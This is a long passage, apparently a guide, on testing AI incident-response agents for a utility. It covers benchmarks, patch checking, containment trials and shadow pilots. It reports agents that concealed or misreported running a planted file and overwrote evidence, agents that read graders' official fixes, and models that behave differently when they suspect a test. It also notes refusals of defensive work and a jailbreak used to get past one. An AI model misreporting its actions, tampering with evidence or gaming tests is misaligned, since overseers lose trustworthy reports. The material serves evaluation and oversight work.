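Amazon staff supplied the incidents, wrote the cases, designed the grading and built the agent. This weakens the results as evidence for a buyer, though it does not make them wrong. People who build both an agent and its test may make the same assumptions in each, for example about which logs an investigator will have. They can also improve the agent using the same cases they later report results on. Begimher and colleagues tested no other agent, so nobody can tell how much of the 97.1% detection rate is due to the agent's ability and how much to easy cases.

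Independent checking would also have caught some inconsistencies in the published numbers. The dismissal rates for the four kinds of case imply about 100 false escalations, but the published total is 85. The overall figure of 41.9% for recovered findings can't be an average of the four results, because it equals the result for unauthorised access and the other three are lower. The average weighted by number of attacks is about 34%. A buyer should ask a vendor for the results case by case, which makes such errors easy to find, and should keep some test cases that the vendor has never seen.

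### Two other designs

Jajodia and colleagues, at Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, released their benchmark, SIABENCH, in March 2026. They compared 11 models in the same simple agent, so differences in the results come mostly from the models. One part of the benchmark has 25 incidents from websites that train junior analysts. The agent receives evidence, such as recorded network traffic or a copy of a computer's memory, and answers questions about what happened, 229 in total. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, correctly answered an average of 81.7% of the questions per incident, but got everything right in only 8 of the 25. Each incident has about nine questions, so a model can answer most of them correctly and still complete few investigations. Mistakes also carried over, since a model that failed to extract a malicious document from the network traffic could not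 answer later questions about it.

Real incidents do not come with a list of questions, and a question can reveal part of the answer. Jajodia and colleagues therefore rewrote the questions that assumed too much. For example, "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" became a question about whether any scanning had taken place and, if so, from where. Rewording could help or hurt a model's performance. A small model named the wrong computer when given the original wording, but checked for scanning and found the right one when given the neutral wording. In another incident, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found a web address when the question mentioned that it led to a PHP file, a common type of web page. Without that hint, the model searched for other file types and missed the address. The utility should give its agent only what an alert would contain.

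The other part of SIABENCH tests triage on 55 real and 80 false network alerts. GPT-5 recognised 52 of the real alerts and dismissed all 80 false ones. This looks far better than the SIR-Bench result, but with three misses in only 55 real alerts, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. The alerts also came from public research recordings in which the harmless traffic was already separate from the attacks or easy to separate by time.

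*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Chinese technology company Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, starts later in an attack. The researchers broke into ten cloud machines over real network connections and saved a copy of each disk. The agent receives the copy along with a security product's alerts and scan results. Only 30–40% of the attackers' actions were of a kind that triggers alerts, so the agent has to search for the rest. Experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints. For each one, graders award points for finding the problem, supporting the finding with evidence and identifying the cause, and separate points for the repair plan.

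Of 23 models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 79.0% of the points for detection, and no model found everything on any machine. On average, the models earned 75.4% for malicious programs, files and network addresses, but only 58.8% for persistence, meaning the changes an intruder makes to survive a restart or clean-up. A verdict would hide this failure too, since an agent may correctly report that a machine is infected and remove the malicious program, yet overlook the scheduled task that reinstalls it an hour later. A conventional scanner earned only 2.1% for persistence.

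| | SIR-Bench | SIABENCH | SecRespond |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | An alert and access to cloud logs | Evidence files with questions, or a network alert | The disk of a hacked machine, with alerts and scan results |
| Cases | 475 attacks and 319 harmless cases | 25 incidents, 55 real alerts and 80 false ones | 10 hacked machines |
| Systems tested | The developer's own agent | 11 models in one agent | 23 models in one agent |
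| Best detection result | 97.1% of attacks | 81.7% of questions per incident | 79.0% of detection points |
| Harmless cases dismissed | 73.4% | All 80, by GPT-5 | Not tested |

The detection percentages measure different things, so readers cannot use them to rank the three systems. SecRespond has no healthy machines, so an agent could call every machine infected without losing points. Its results therefore give no basis for a limit on false alarms.

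Refusals also complicate the scores. Claude Opus 4.7 declined to work on one of the ten machines for safety reasons, and Wang and colleagues averaged its results over the other nine. Counting the refusal as zero would have lowered the model's detection score to 71.1%, below those of several other models. In SIABENCH, GPT-5 flagged some defensive questions as breaches of its usage policy, and the testers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions, to make it finish. A utility would not run its agent with a jailbreak, so its gate should count a refusal as a failure because the attack still goes uninvestigated.

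Sandbox results can also guide improvements. Wang and colleagues gave agents a written routine based on how experienced responders search a machine and plan repairs. Claude Opus 4.7's detection of persistence rose from 68% to 88% with the routine. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 11 or 12 points on two machines, probably because the model stopped after checking the places the routine listed. A change that helps on average can still make an agent worse at particular cases, so the utility should rerun the whole set after each change.

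### Checking what the agent did

A detailed, well-written report can still be false. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents report their own security failures. They gave 15 models a simple data-processing task in a folder containing a planted file with the same name as a standard Python module. Python could load this file by mistake when the agent ran an ordinary script. If loaded, the file left a harmless marker to show that it had run, and the task continued normally.

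The planted file ran in 62 of 90 trials. In 49 of those 62, the agent did not mention the security problem in its final report. In three trials, the agent reported that the file had not run, though in one of them independent logs recorded 19 runs. The file also ran in 10 of the 29 trials in which the model explained in writing how the trap worked. Only GPT-6 Astra avoided the trap in all six of its trials.

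These were general-purpose agents doing an everyday task, and an agent with security instructions might be more careful. But a security agent is more likely to meet such a file, because it regularly opens folders that an intruder has used. An agent that runs the intruder's code while investigating makes the incident worse, even if its verdict is correct.

Inspecting the sandbox afterwards would not have been enough either. Agents deleted or overwrote the marker in ten of the trials where the file had run. In another trial, the file never ran, but the agent wrote its own report in the marker's place, which made it look as though the file had run. Yang and colleagues could tell these cases apart because a monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the files. The utility needs a similar record of commands, file changes and network connections, kept where the agent cannot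 edit it. Graders can then check whether the agent ran the searches it cites, opened or executed anything unsafe, or altered the evidence.

### Memorised cases

A language model may have seen a test case, or even its solution, during training. This is called test contamination, and it makes an agent look better at investigation than it is. The risk was high for SIABENCH because solutions to its 25 incidents were already online. Jajodia and colleagues reworded the descriptions, removed the names of companies and users, and gave the evidence files neutral names, such as "capture.pcap" instead of "steal.pcap". These changes remove cues that might trigger a memorised answer, but the contents of the files stay the same, so a model could still recognise a distinctive address or program.

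A stronger check uses cases that appeared after the model's training data ended. Jajodia and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o seven such challenges and gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o four newer ones.

| Model | Main set of 25 incidents | Seven newer challenges | Four most recent challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.0% | 41 of 68 questions (60.3%) | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 25 of 68 questions (36.8%) | 15 of 20 questions (75.0%) |
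| GPT-5 | 80.7% | Not tested | 17 of 20 questions (85.0%) |

The scores do not establish how much contamination affected the results, although Jajodia and colleagues conclude that it had little influence because the ranking of the models stayed the same. Two models scored 11 and 21 percentage points lower on the seven newer challenges, as would be expected if they had memorised some of the older answers. But GPT-4o scored twice as high on the last four challenges as on the seven, though all of them were new to it, so the challenges evidently differ a great deal in difficulty. That could also explain the drop. To separate the two causes, testers would need new and old cases of equal difficulty, perhaps judged by how well human analysts do on both.

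The most recent models are the hardest to test this way because little new material has appeared since their training ended. Jajodia and colleagues had to leave out Claude 4.5 Sonnet, their best-performing model, for that reason. SecRespond is now public too, so future models may have trained on it, which will make a high score harder to interpret.

Staging new attacks for the test helps because it produces logs that no model has seen, although the technique may still be familiar. Wang and colleagues found that the easiest of their ten machines was one hacked through a famous flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and they attribute this to the models' familiarity with the flaw. The utility should keep its gate cases private and avoid sending them to a supplier that may train on them. If the agent can reach the internet during the test, testers must also make sure it doesn't look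 up a published solution.

### Local context, new attacks and suspicion of a test

A sandbox contains only the context its builders thought to include. In SIR-Bench, the material the agent can search always contains clear evidence that a harmless case is harmless. The utility's real alerts often lack such evidence. For example, a contractor may log in at two in the morning to service a pump when the appointment is recorded only in a paper logbook or remembered by a supervisor. Escalating this login would be reasonable, but it would still add to the analysts' queue. The agent's false-alarm rate could therefore be higher on live alerts than in the sandbox. It could also miss more real incidents if the organisation's many undocumented exceptions lead it to dismiss odd behaviour.

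Testers can't stage a technique that nobody has thought of, but they can approximate one by withholding a whole family of attacks from the people who tune the agent. For example, if the developers never see attacks that enter through a supplier's software update, the agent's results on those attacks give some idea of how it handles unfamiliar ones. The approximation is rough because the underlying model's training data may have included descriptions of such attacks. The red team tests the agent against prompt injection and opponents who adapt to it.

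The agent may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), cited by Yang and colleagues, found that leading models can distinguish records of evaluations from records of real use. A model's beliefs about its surroundings can affect what it does. ABC News reports that in Anthropic's review of its test incidents, older models carried on after finding evidence that they had reached the open internet, but the newest one stopped.

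A small sandbox contains many clues that it is a test, such as newly created accounts, machines with no history and an absence of ordinary staff activity. An agent that notices them might investigate more thoroughly than it would in normal operation. It might also assume that there is an attack to find, because exercises usually contain one. Testers can fill the environment with old files and routine activity, and search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. But the agent may recognise the test without writing that down, so a better check is to compare its behaviour on similar cases in the sandbox and in live data.

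### A measured gap

Microsoft has published results in both kinds of setting for Project Ire, a prototype agent that takes a software file apart, without any information about its origin, and decides whether it is malicious. *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (August 2025) reports results for a public collection of Windows drivers, the programs that connect the operating system to hardware, and for nearly 4,000 files awaiting review by Microsoft's experts.

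| | Public drivers | Files awaiting expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious files detected | 83% | 26% |
| Share of harmless files flagged | 2% | 4% |
| Share of flagged files that were malicious | 98% | 89% |

The miss rate rose from 17% to 74%, while the share of flagged files that were malicious fell only from 98% to 89%. A buyer who looked only at that share would hardly notice that detection had worsened. The share stayed high partly because malicious files were common. The second group's three percentages together imply that more than half of its files were malicious, compared with 1% of the utility's alerts.

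The fall from 83% to 26% reflects more than the move out of the laboratory. The second group contained only files that none of Microsoft's other automated tools could classify, so they were unusually hard. They were also newer than the training data of the models inside Project Ire, whereas the malicious drivers came from a public database that the models might have seen. Difficulty, novelty and memorisation could each account for part of the fall. Microsoft would have had to test the agent on new files of ordinary difficulty as well to separate their effects.

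## Testing patches and containment actions in a sandbox

When an agent identifies an attack, its response has to stop the attack, keep the service running and let people undo what the agent did. These aims can conflict. Switching off a server stops an intruder who is using it but also stops the plant functions that depend on it, while a narrower block may leave the intruder another way in.

All 23 models in SecRespond scored higher for finding problems than for planning repairs, and GPT-5.5 scored 34.7 percentage points lower on repairs. Wang and colleagues found that agents tended to propose the obvious first fix and leave out the rest. Their graders assessed only the written plans, so the scores don't show whether the repairs would have worked. Testers have to carry out the repairs to find out.

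### Checking a patch

A patch changes a program's code to remove a flaw. Testers first reproduce the flaw with an exploit, an input that makes the unpatched program crash or do something forbidden, because an exploit that never worked can't show whether the patch did. In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) recorded each attempt as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. They counted timeouts and failed builds as inconclusive, because otherwise a broken test environment would look like a successful repair. Some flaws appear only intermittently, so Le, Shi and Xing (2026) ran each exploit ten times in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*.

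Testers then install the patch and run the exploit again. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds a step in which testers remove the patch and confirm that the exploit works again. This makes it less likely that some other change in the sandbox stopped the exploit. All 23 patches in that study passed, but the results came from the AI system's own transcripts, and the researchers did not rerun the exploits. Even a reliable result shows only that the patch blocks the one input tested.

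The program's existing tests show only whether the patch has broken anything they cover. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty patch that passed such tests. In the programming language PHP, the "range" function, which builds a list of values between two limits, crashed on certain mixtures of input types. An AI system's patch stopped the crash by making the function report an error for such mixtures, and PHP's roughly 18,700 existing tests still passed. But PHP is supposed to accept some of these mixtures, such as the number 9.9 with a "0" written as text, and the patched function rejected them.

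PHP's developers had added a test for this case when they wrote their own fix. Researchers can therefore judge an agent's patches for old flaws by running the tests that developers added with their fixes. A utility facing a new flaw has no such test, because nobody has fixed the flaw yet.

An attacker who finds one route closed will try a similar one, so testers also vary the exploit. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe a flaw in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could make it write files outside the folder the user had chosen. The 2016 fix checked only that a file's path began with the same characters as the folder's path. If the chosen folder was called "target", files could still be written to a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL". The developers fixed this more than nine years later.

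In P2Patch, one agent writes a patch and another attacks the result. In 41 of 101 runs, the attacking agent found a new working exploit after the patch blocked the original one. Some of these may be the same attack in another form, since the system did not check for that automatically. The search can also end too early, as four runs were still producing new exploits at the four-round limit. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of automatically altered inputs, widens the search. But *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch can pass all such checks while the flaw remains reachable by another path.

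A patch may also make a program wrong without making it crash. To detect this, testers run the program on harmless inputs before and after the change and compare the results. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch to mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, in which an agent added a check at the point of the crash. The mistake lay in an earlier step, so some inputs still silently produced wrong results. Shen and colleagues could compare patched programs with correctly repaired ones, but for a new flaw testers have only the unpatched program, and a person has to decide which differences the repair should have caused. Testers also can't detect errors on inputs they didn't try.

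In the last check, people read the patch. Experts can often recognise a fix that treats only the symptom, but they mostly find the problems they look for. The two reviewers in the P2Patch study checked for lost functions, weakened security code, deleted tests and new risks, but their checklist did not cover whether the repair was complete. They rejected one patch, and the system ended with 98 accepted patches. According to the published totals, 22 of these still let through at least one attack that the official fix blocks.

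The sandbox must also keep the official fix away from the agent. Le and colleagues saw one agent download it from the web, another find the same change in the project's history, and a third read it in a folder meant for the graders. Setup errors can also make good patches fail. Some agents wrote their own tests in a file that the grading software later tried to change, and the software recorded the conflict as a failed patch. In one complete run, such conflicts affected about 32% of cases.

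### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to develop systems that find and repair flaws without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final, held in August 2025, in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Seven teams, chosen from 42, each received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Their systems then worked alone for about 143 hours on widely used open-source software. The 48 scored projects contained 63 planted flaws, most of them written for the contest so that models could not have memorised the fixes. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, three unscored rounds preceded the final.

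A working patch earned three to six points, and an exploit earned one or two. Correctly judging whether a code scanner's warning was real earned up to one point. Teams could gain up to seven points by linking findings about the same flaw, or lose up to seven by linking findings wrongly. Late submissions earned as little as half the points. The organisers ran each patch against exploits from all the teams, which is a stronger check than using only the exploit that the patch's author had.

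Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. The other four teams scored between 9.6 and 153.7. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. The systems in second and third place stopped making progress partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. A low score therefore doesn't establish that a system writes poor patches. Buyers have a reason to run a candidate system for days at full load, since short tests would miss this kind of failure.

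The contest's scoring also penalised errors lightly. A team lost only 6% of its points on a project if half of its submissions there were wrong. Just 31.7% of Theori's patches counted as correct, mainly because of bursts of invalid submissions on one or two projects. Theori lost 16.3 points to accuracy penalties, about 7% of its total, though it would have finished second without them. This scoring encourages experiment, but an organisation deciding whether to install patches on live machines needs a much stricter standard.

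### How many passing patches are wrong

Zhang and colleagues also gave the planted flaws to two simpler systems, Claude Code and an agent called MultiRetrieval. Experts then reviewed the patches that had passed every automated check, which took about a person-week for each system. They judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches wrong, and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57. Some patches stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. One made an image library produce the wrong colours, and another introduced a memory leak.

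Other studies used different checks and found similar rates.

| Study | Patches that had passed simpler checks | Closer inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 53 by Claude Code, 57 by MultiRetrieval | Expert review | 37.7% and 45.6% wrong |
| Yu and colleagues | Patches by three systems, from a set of 209 flaws | Developers' new tests | Over 40% failed |
| Le and colleagues | 101 by Claude Opus 4.7, from a set of 112 flaws | Developers' new tests | 32.7% failed |
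| Iranmanesh and colleagues | 99 by Claude Haiku 4.5 | New attacks by another agent | 41% bypassed |
| Shen and colleagues | Patches by the three best of 11 agents, from a set of 213 flaws | More exploits and comparison of behaviour | Share of flaws solved fell from over 97% to roughly half |

These figures do not all measure the same fault. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies away from where the program crashes, which makes them harder than average. Developers' tests can also reject a good patch that solves the problem differently. *PatchEval* (2025), another benchmark, had some tests that were tied to one particular fix, and its maintainers replaced them in July 2026. On the revised set, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol solved 193 of 230 cases (83.9%).

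Newer models did better in the study by Le and colleagues, where the share of exploit-blocking patches that failed the developers' tests fell from 43.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 32.7% with Opus 4.7. People also write faulty patches. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites a finding that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% failing to close the hole completely and 5% opening a new one. That finding covers different flaws and uses a different method, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

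Thorough checking probably reduces the share of wrong patches. In the AI Cyber Challenge, 16–21% of the patches from Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits were wrong, about half the rate of the two simpler systems. The more accurate teams tried several exploits on each patch, fuzzed the patched program or had a language model criticise the repair. Even if only 16% of patches were wrong, a utility that installed 30 a year would install about five bad ones, so a person should still review each patch before it reaches a critical machine.

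### Containment on a copy of the network

Containment changes the connections between machines, so testers need a copy of the network to try it on. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on 37 virtual machines, with an automated attacker and simulated staff who sent emails and opened files. The defending agent could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network. Each run lasted two hours, after which the researchers restored every machine from a snapshot, a saved copy of its state, so that all runs began the same way.

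The table gives the average total cost of the machines the attacker captured and the machines the defender disabled in runs with simulated staff. Lower totals are better.

| Defender | Attacker heads straight for its target | Attacker explores the network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule that responds to every recognised sign of attack | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained without false alarms | 13,205 | 14,270 |
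| Agent trained with some false alarms | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the direct attacker, every automated defender led to more total harm than not responding would have. The agent trained without false alarms limited the attacker's damage to 1,435, compared with 2,141 for the human operators, but it caused 11,770 in disruption, compared with their 815. The agent would still have scored better than the operators on a test that measured only whether the attack stopped. Only five people took part, and the scenario gave great weight to keeping machines available, so the size of the gap could differ elsewhere.

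Nyberg and colleagues gave each machine its own availability value. A utility also has to know what depends on each machine, since isolating one server that checks passwords could lock staff out of twenty others. Connection records show many dependencies but miss rarely used ones, such as a billing job that runs once a month. Testers can find more by isolating each machine in the sandbox copy when no attack is under way, running the monthly and emergency procedures, and noting what stops working.

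An action can also fail halfway. Isolating a laptop may require separate commands to block its wired and wireless connections, and the second may never arrive. Nyberg and colleagues counted an action as in force as soon as the agent sent the command. Machines that the agent had supposedly disabled sometimes appeared in later alerts, in some cases because commands were lost in transit. Testers should therefore deliberately interrupt the action after each step. A sound system checks the result on the network itself, then completes or undoes the action and tells an analyst.

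Rollback, the return to the earlier state, needs its own test because the action may cut off the route the undo command would take. The range avoided this by leaving each blocked machine's link to the monitoring system open. A machine that is switched off can't receive a command, so someone has to start it another way. Restoring a snapshot can't replace this test, because on a live system it would erase everything recorded since the snapshot. Testers should use the same undo procedure staff would use, including once with the agent unavailable. They should then compare the network settings with those from before the action, because a forgotten firewall rule may not cause trouble until weeks later.

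### From simulation to real networks

Most research on autonomous cyber defence uses simulators because two-hour runs on virtual machines are too slow for training. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) explains that a simulated machine is only a set of variables that the program updates, whereas emulation runs actual systems. The best-known simulator is CybORG, the basis of the CAGE challenges, in which researchers submit agents that defend a simulated network. Most of these agents use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) also tried LLM agents in the fourth challenge.

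Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) know of no defender in production that uses reinforcement learning to choose its responses (*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*). One obstacle is that simulators can make the job too easy. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) notes that the CybORG simulator shows the defender the attacker's actions by default, while a real defender has to infer them from unreliable alerts. CybORG also offers fewer actions than human defenders have.

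The scores can be misleading. In the fourth challenge, the simulator discards a command without any error message if the agent that should carry it out is still busy, but the team still loses a point if the command was to restore a machine. When Rice and colleagues switched off one defender's check for busy agents, its average score fell by 146 points, which more than doubled its losses, even though every action that took effect was the same as before. They also found that two identical defenders could differ by up to 14.9 points through chance alone, which is more than the 4.65 points that separated first and second place on the challenge's leaderboard.

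An agent may also learn to rely on details of the simulator it was trained in. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) moved attacking agents between simulators. One agent won 99.1% of its games in its training simulator but only 47.4% in another, even though the researchers had translated the observations and actions for it. The paper did not test defenders, but a defender trained in one simulator could have the same weakness.

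*Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) reports that researchers used CybORG's emulator on Amazon's cloud to check that actions had the same effects as in the simulator. This check helps, but the simulated network may still differ from a particular company's. The trial by Nyberg and colleagues is more informative because their agents trained in a simulator and then faced attacks on virtual machines. Adding a 1% rate of false and missed signals to the training cut the agent's penalty against the direct attacker by more than half. A simulator that includes the errors of real alerts therefore prepares agents better, although even the improved agent did far worse than people. The utility can use simulator scores to help choose which agents to try, but it should base its gate on tests with a copy of its own network.

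### A containment test for the utility

Suppose the utility wants to know whether its agent can safely isolate an office laptop. The copy includes the maintenance planner's laptop, the servers it uses, a control-room display and simulated pumps. A staged intruder on the laptop tries to connect to the file server every five seconds. A recorder that the agent cannot edit logs every connection. The utility sets these limits itself before the test:

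| Requirement | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Attack stopped | Within 60 seconds of the agent's command, all the intruder's attempts fail, and they keep failing for 30 minutes |
| Service kept | All 12 services on the utility's list keep working, and the control room never waits more than 5 seconds for new pump readings |
| Time to restore | Within 10 minutes of an operator's undo command, the laptop has its old connections back and the network settings match those from before the test |

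In one run, the intruder's last successful connection comes 22 seconds after the command, and the next 360 attempts all fail. Restoring the laptop takes four minutes. But the laptop also runs a small program that texts the on-call engineer about pump faults, and those messages have stopped. The agent therefore fails the test, even though it diagnosed the infection correctly and stopped the intruder. The utility moves the program to a server, restores the copy from its snapshot and repeats the test.

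The testers then break the connection to the firewall after the agent has blocked the laptop's wired link but before it has blocked the wireless one. To pass, the agent must detect within two minutes that the laptop is still online, complete or undo the block, and alert an analyst.

By the earlier formula, 59 clean runs would rule out a failure rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence. At 45 minutes each, the runs would take about 44 hours, or less if several copies run in parallel. They should cover different laptops, attacks and points of interruption. Even if every run passes, the copy may still lack a dependency that nobody knew about, so the utility would begin with a few laptops it can do without.

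## Running a pilot on live data without giving the system authority

A copy of the network contains only what its builders knew about, so in the next stage the agent works on the utility's own alerts as they arrive. It runs in shadow, meaning it records what it would do but has no power to do it. Analysts run the SOC as before, so a wrong decision by the agent has no effect.

Hospitals test diagnostic software in the same way, and call it shadow mode or a silent trial. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation in which the AI's findings were hidden from radiologists and other clinicians, and staff reviewed the findings afterwards. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how such software enters use, reports wide differences between trials and a lack of formal guidance, and the utility, like the hospitals,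 will have to write its own rules.

### From read-only access to adjudication

The utility first gives the agent an account that can read alerts and logs but can't change anything. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an AI assistant they built for a university's SOC. It could call only a fixed list of read-only functions, so a run that went wrong did no more than waste an investigation. The models ran on a machine inside the SOC, which kept hostnames and people's identities within the organisation. Read-only access still carries some risk. Looking up an intruder's website can reveal that someone is investigating, and heavy searches can slow the log system for everyone else.

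For each alert, the pilot software stores the agent's decision with the time, the model version, the instructions and the searches the agent ran. It must do this before an analyst closes the case, because an agent that can read the analyst's closing note can copy the answer. The software also records timeouts and refusals, which the team counts according to the written gate criteria.

The analysts must not see the agent's decision either, or the comparison will partly measure how persuasive the agent is. Each alert then has two separate decisions, which can combine in four ways.

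| | Agent would escalate | Agent would close |
|---|---|---|
| **Analyst escalated** | Both suspect an attack, and the investigation shows whether they were right | Possible miss by the agent; adjudicators check every case |
| **Analyst closed** | False alarm by the agent or miss by the analyst; adjudicators check a random sample | Nobody suspects anything, and misses stay hidden unless someone samples these alerts |

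The adjudicators are senior analysts who re-examine the evidence without knowing which decision came from the agent. They need to check some of the cases that only the agent would escalate, because the original analysts may have been wrong to close them. Spending even one minute on each of 10,000 weekly alerts would take 167 hours, so analysts probably close many of them quickly.

Some disagreements have no clear answer. In the university's SOC, the assistant called seven alerts malicious that analysts had closed as harmless, and Banstola and colleagues considered only one of the seven a clear error by the assistant. Five of the other six depended on how far an internet address's clean reputation should outweigh a match with known malicious traffic. The utility can write rules for such questions before the pilot. Adjudicators will still need a third verdict, "undecided", and the team should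 calculate the miss rate twice, once counting undecided cases as attacks and once not.

### A fixed period and a written plan

The utility's first gate requires 473 attacks. About 100 arrive each week, so the pilot has to last roughly five weeks, if the team can find them all. *The silent trial*, which discusses this stage for clinical AI, advises hospitals to make sure enough patients will arrive within a reasonable time. Five weeks also includes a month-end, when the billing jobs run. Nobody changes the agent's model or instructions during the pilot. If a fault is too serious to leave, the team repairs it and restarts the count.

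Before looking at the results, the team also decides how to analyse them. People who have spent months on a system want it to pass, and they can usually find a reason to exclude a day when it performed badly.

Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, gives a detailed example of such a plan, though for software that was not a security system. The software read reports that other AI programs had written for a user and flagged passages that sounded plausible but were false, such as an account of a "platform crisis" that a program had made up from an error page. Wu ran it in shadow for 26 days, from 30 June to 25 July 2026, and set three conditions for promotion before reading the data:

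- No systematic false alarm remained unrepaired.
- The software had caught at least one real fault, or had gone the whole period without a false alarm.
- It cost almost nothing to run on quiet days.

Shadow running proved useful before the 26 days began. In a trial run, the software flagged a star rating that legitimately appeared in about ten sources, a false alarm that would have recurred every day. Wu fixed the rule, and the software flagged nothing during the 26 days. It met the conditions, so Wu let its findings affect quality scores and alerts. It also flagged nothing in another 12 days of data. Under the plan, Wu could not present the absence of findings as success, so he reported the share of correct findings as undefined.

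The utility could adopt the method, but it would need stricter conditions. A detector earned promotion under Wu's conditions even though it had caught nothing in live use. In a separate test, its fixed rules had missed all four faults of types they were not written to catch. An agent that escalated nothing at the utility for five weeks would have missed about 500 attacks. The plan for the second period is also dated 31 July, five days after live use began, although Wu had not yet read that period's data. The utility can avoid doubts about whether the data influenced its plan by giving the plan to someone outside the project before the pilot starts.

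The software that runs and monitors the pilot can also fail. Wu lists ten faults in the monitoring software that had raised no alarm. Its automated tests wrote invented failures into the real results file for about two months, and the program never received the setting that should have switched it from shadow to live use. At the utility, a broken connection could stop alerts from reaching the agent, and a careless reader of the results would conclude that the agent had worked for a week without errors. Sending a known test alert every day would expose the broken connection.

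### Why checking escalated alerts is not enough

Reviewing only the escalated alerts, which analysts read anyway, would uncover the agent's false alarms but none of its misses, because a missed attack is always among the alerts the agent closed. At the error rates from SIR-Bench, the agent would escalate about 2,735 alerts a week, 97 of them real attacks. If it caught only 50 attacks and missed another 50, it would escalate about 2,690 alerts, and analysts could not tell from those alerts that it had missed any.

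Someone therefore has to recheck closed alerts. The agent closes about 7,265 a week. Suppose analysts recheck 300 of them at random and find that all are harmless. By the earlier formula, this rules out only an attack rate of about 1% or more among the closed alerts. Since 1% of 7,265 is about 72, the agent could still be missing up to about 72 of the week's 100 attacks.

| Closed alerts checked, all harmless | Missed attacks a week that remain possible | Chance that an agent missing 3 a week gets this result |
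|---|---|---|
| 300 | Up to about 72 | 88% |
| 1,000 | Up to about 22 | 66% |
| 4,350 | Up to about 5 | 17% |
| 21,760 | Up to about 1 | About 1 in 8,000 |

To rule out more than five missed attacks a week, the team would need to check about 4,350 closed alerts and find no missed attacks. At ten minutes each, the checks would take one person about 18 working weeks. An agent that misses three attacks a week is within the limit of five, but it would pass only about one time in six because the sample would probably include at least one of its misses. To confirm that the agent meets the utility's own limit of one missed attack a week, analysts would have to reread every closed alert for three weeks, by which time about 300 attacks would have arrived.

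These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every attack they see. If reviewers overlook one in five, the system could still be missing up to about 90 attacks a week even when 300 checks find none.

During shadow running, the analysts' decisions will expose some of the agent's misses. If analysts catch 85–90% of attacks, as Begimher and colleagues estimate, and their errors are independent of the agent's, they will catch most of what it misses. But some attacks are hard for everyone. Tsegai and colleagues found 26 attacks that five common agent designs all missed. Those designs shared one underlying model, so analysts may share fewer mistakes with the agent than the designs shared with each other, but the utility can't assume that they share none.

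### Sampling by risk

Reviewers can find missed attacks faster by first checking alerts that the system dismissed after its log searches returned no records. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, agents dismissed many attacks this way. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong log or the wrong hour. The sixth design, which requires stronger evidence to close an alert, never decided on an attack alert without retrieving at least one record. It escalated 23 of the 26 attacks that all five other designs missed.

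The utility could therefore recheck closures that followed an empty search, closures of alerts from the plant network, and closures of alert types new to the agent. Suppose 500 of the week's closures fall into these groups and contain two of the three missed attacks. Reviewers who read all 500 have a good chance of finding both. If they instead read 500 closures chosen at random each week, they would find a missed attack about once in five weeks.

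They still need a random sample of the rest, because the third missed attack is among the other 6,765 closures. To estimate the total, the team scales up each group separately and adds the results:

estimated missed attacks = sum over groups of (closures in the group × attacks found / closures checked)

For example, reviewers check 250 of the 500 risky closures and find one attack, then check 250 of the other 6,765 closures and find none. The estimate is two missed attacks, but that figure alone would be falsely reassuring because the 250 clean checks do not rule out about 80 more.

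### Planting attacks

Testers can measure the miss rate more directly by planting attacks in the live data, because they know the right answers in advance. Planting 95 attacks a week would supply 475 over a five-week pilot, enough for the first gate, without anyone having to search 36,000 closed alerts for them. The attacks must be distinct incidents, because many versions of a few scripts would again count as far fewer tests.

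Staging all the test attacks on live machines would give analysts 95 extra incidents a week. Most could instead be recorded traces, inserted into the alerts and logs the agent reads but hidden from analysts. The few attacks that analysts also see need a coordinator who keeps the list of tests secret and can stop a response before it disrupts the plant.

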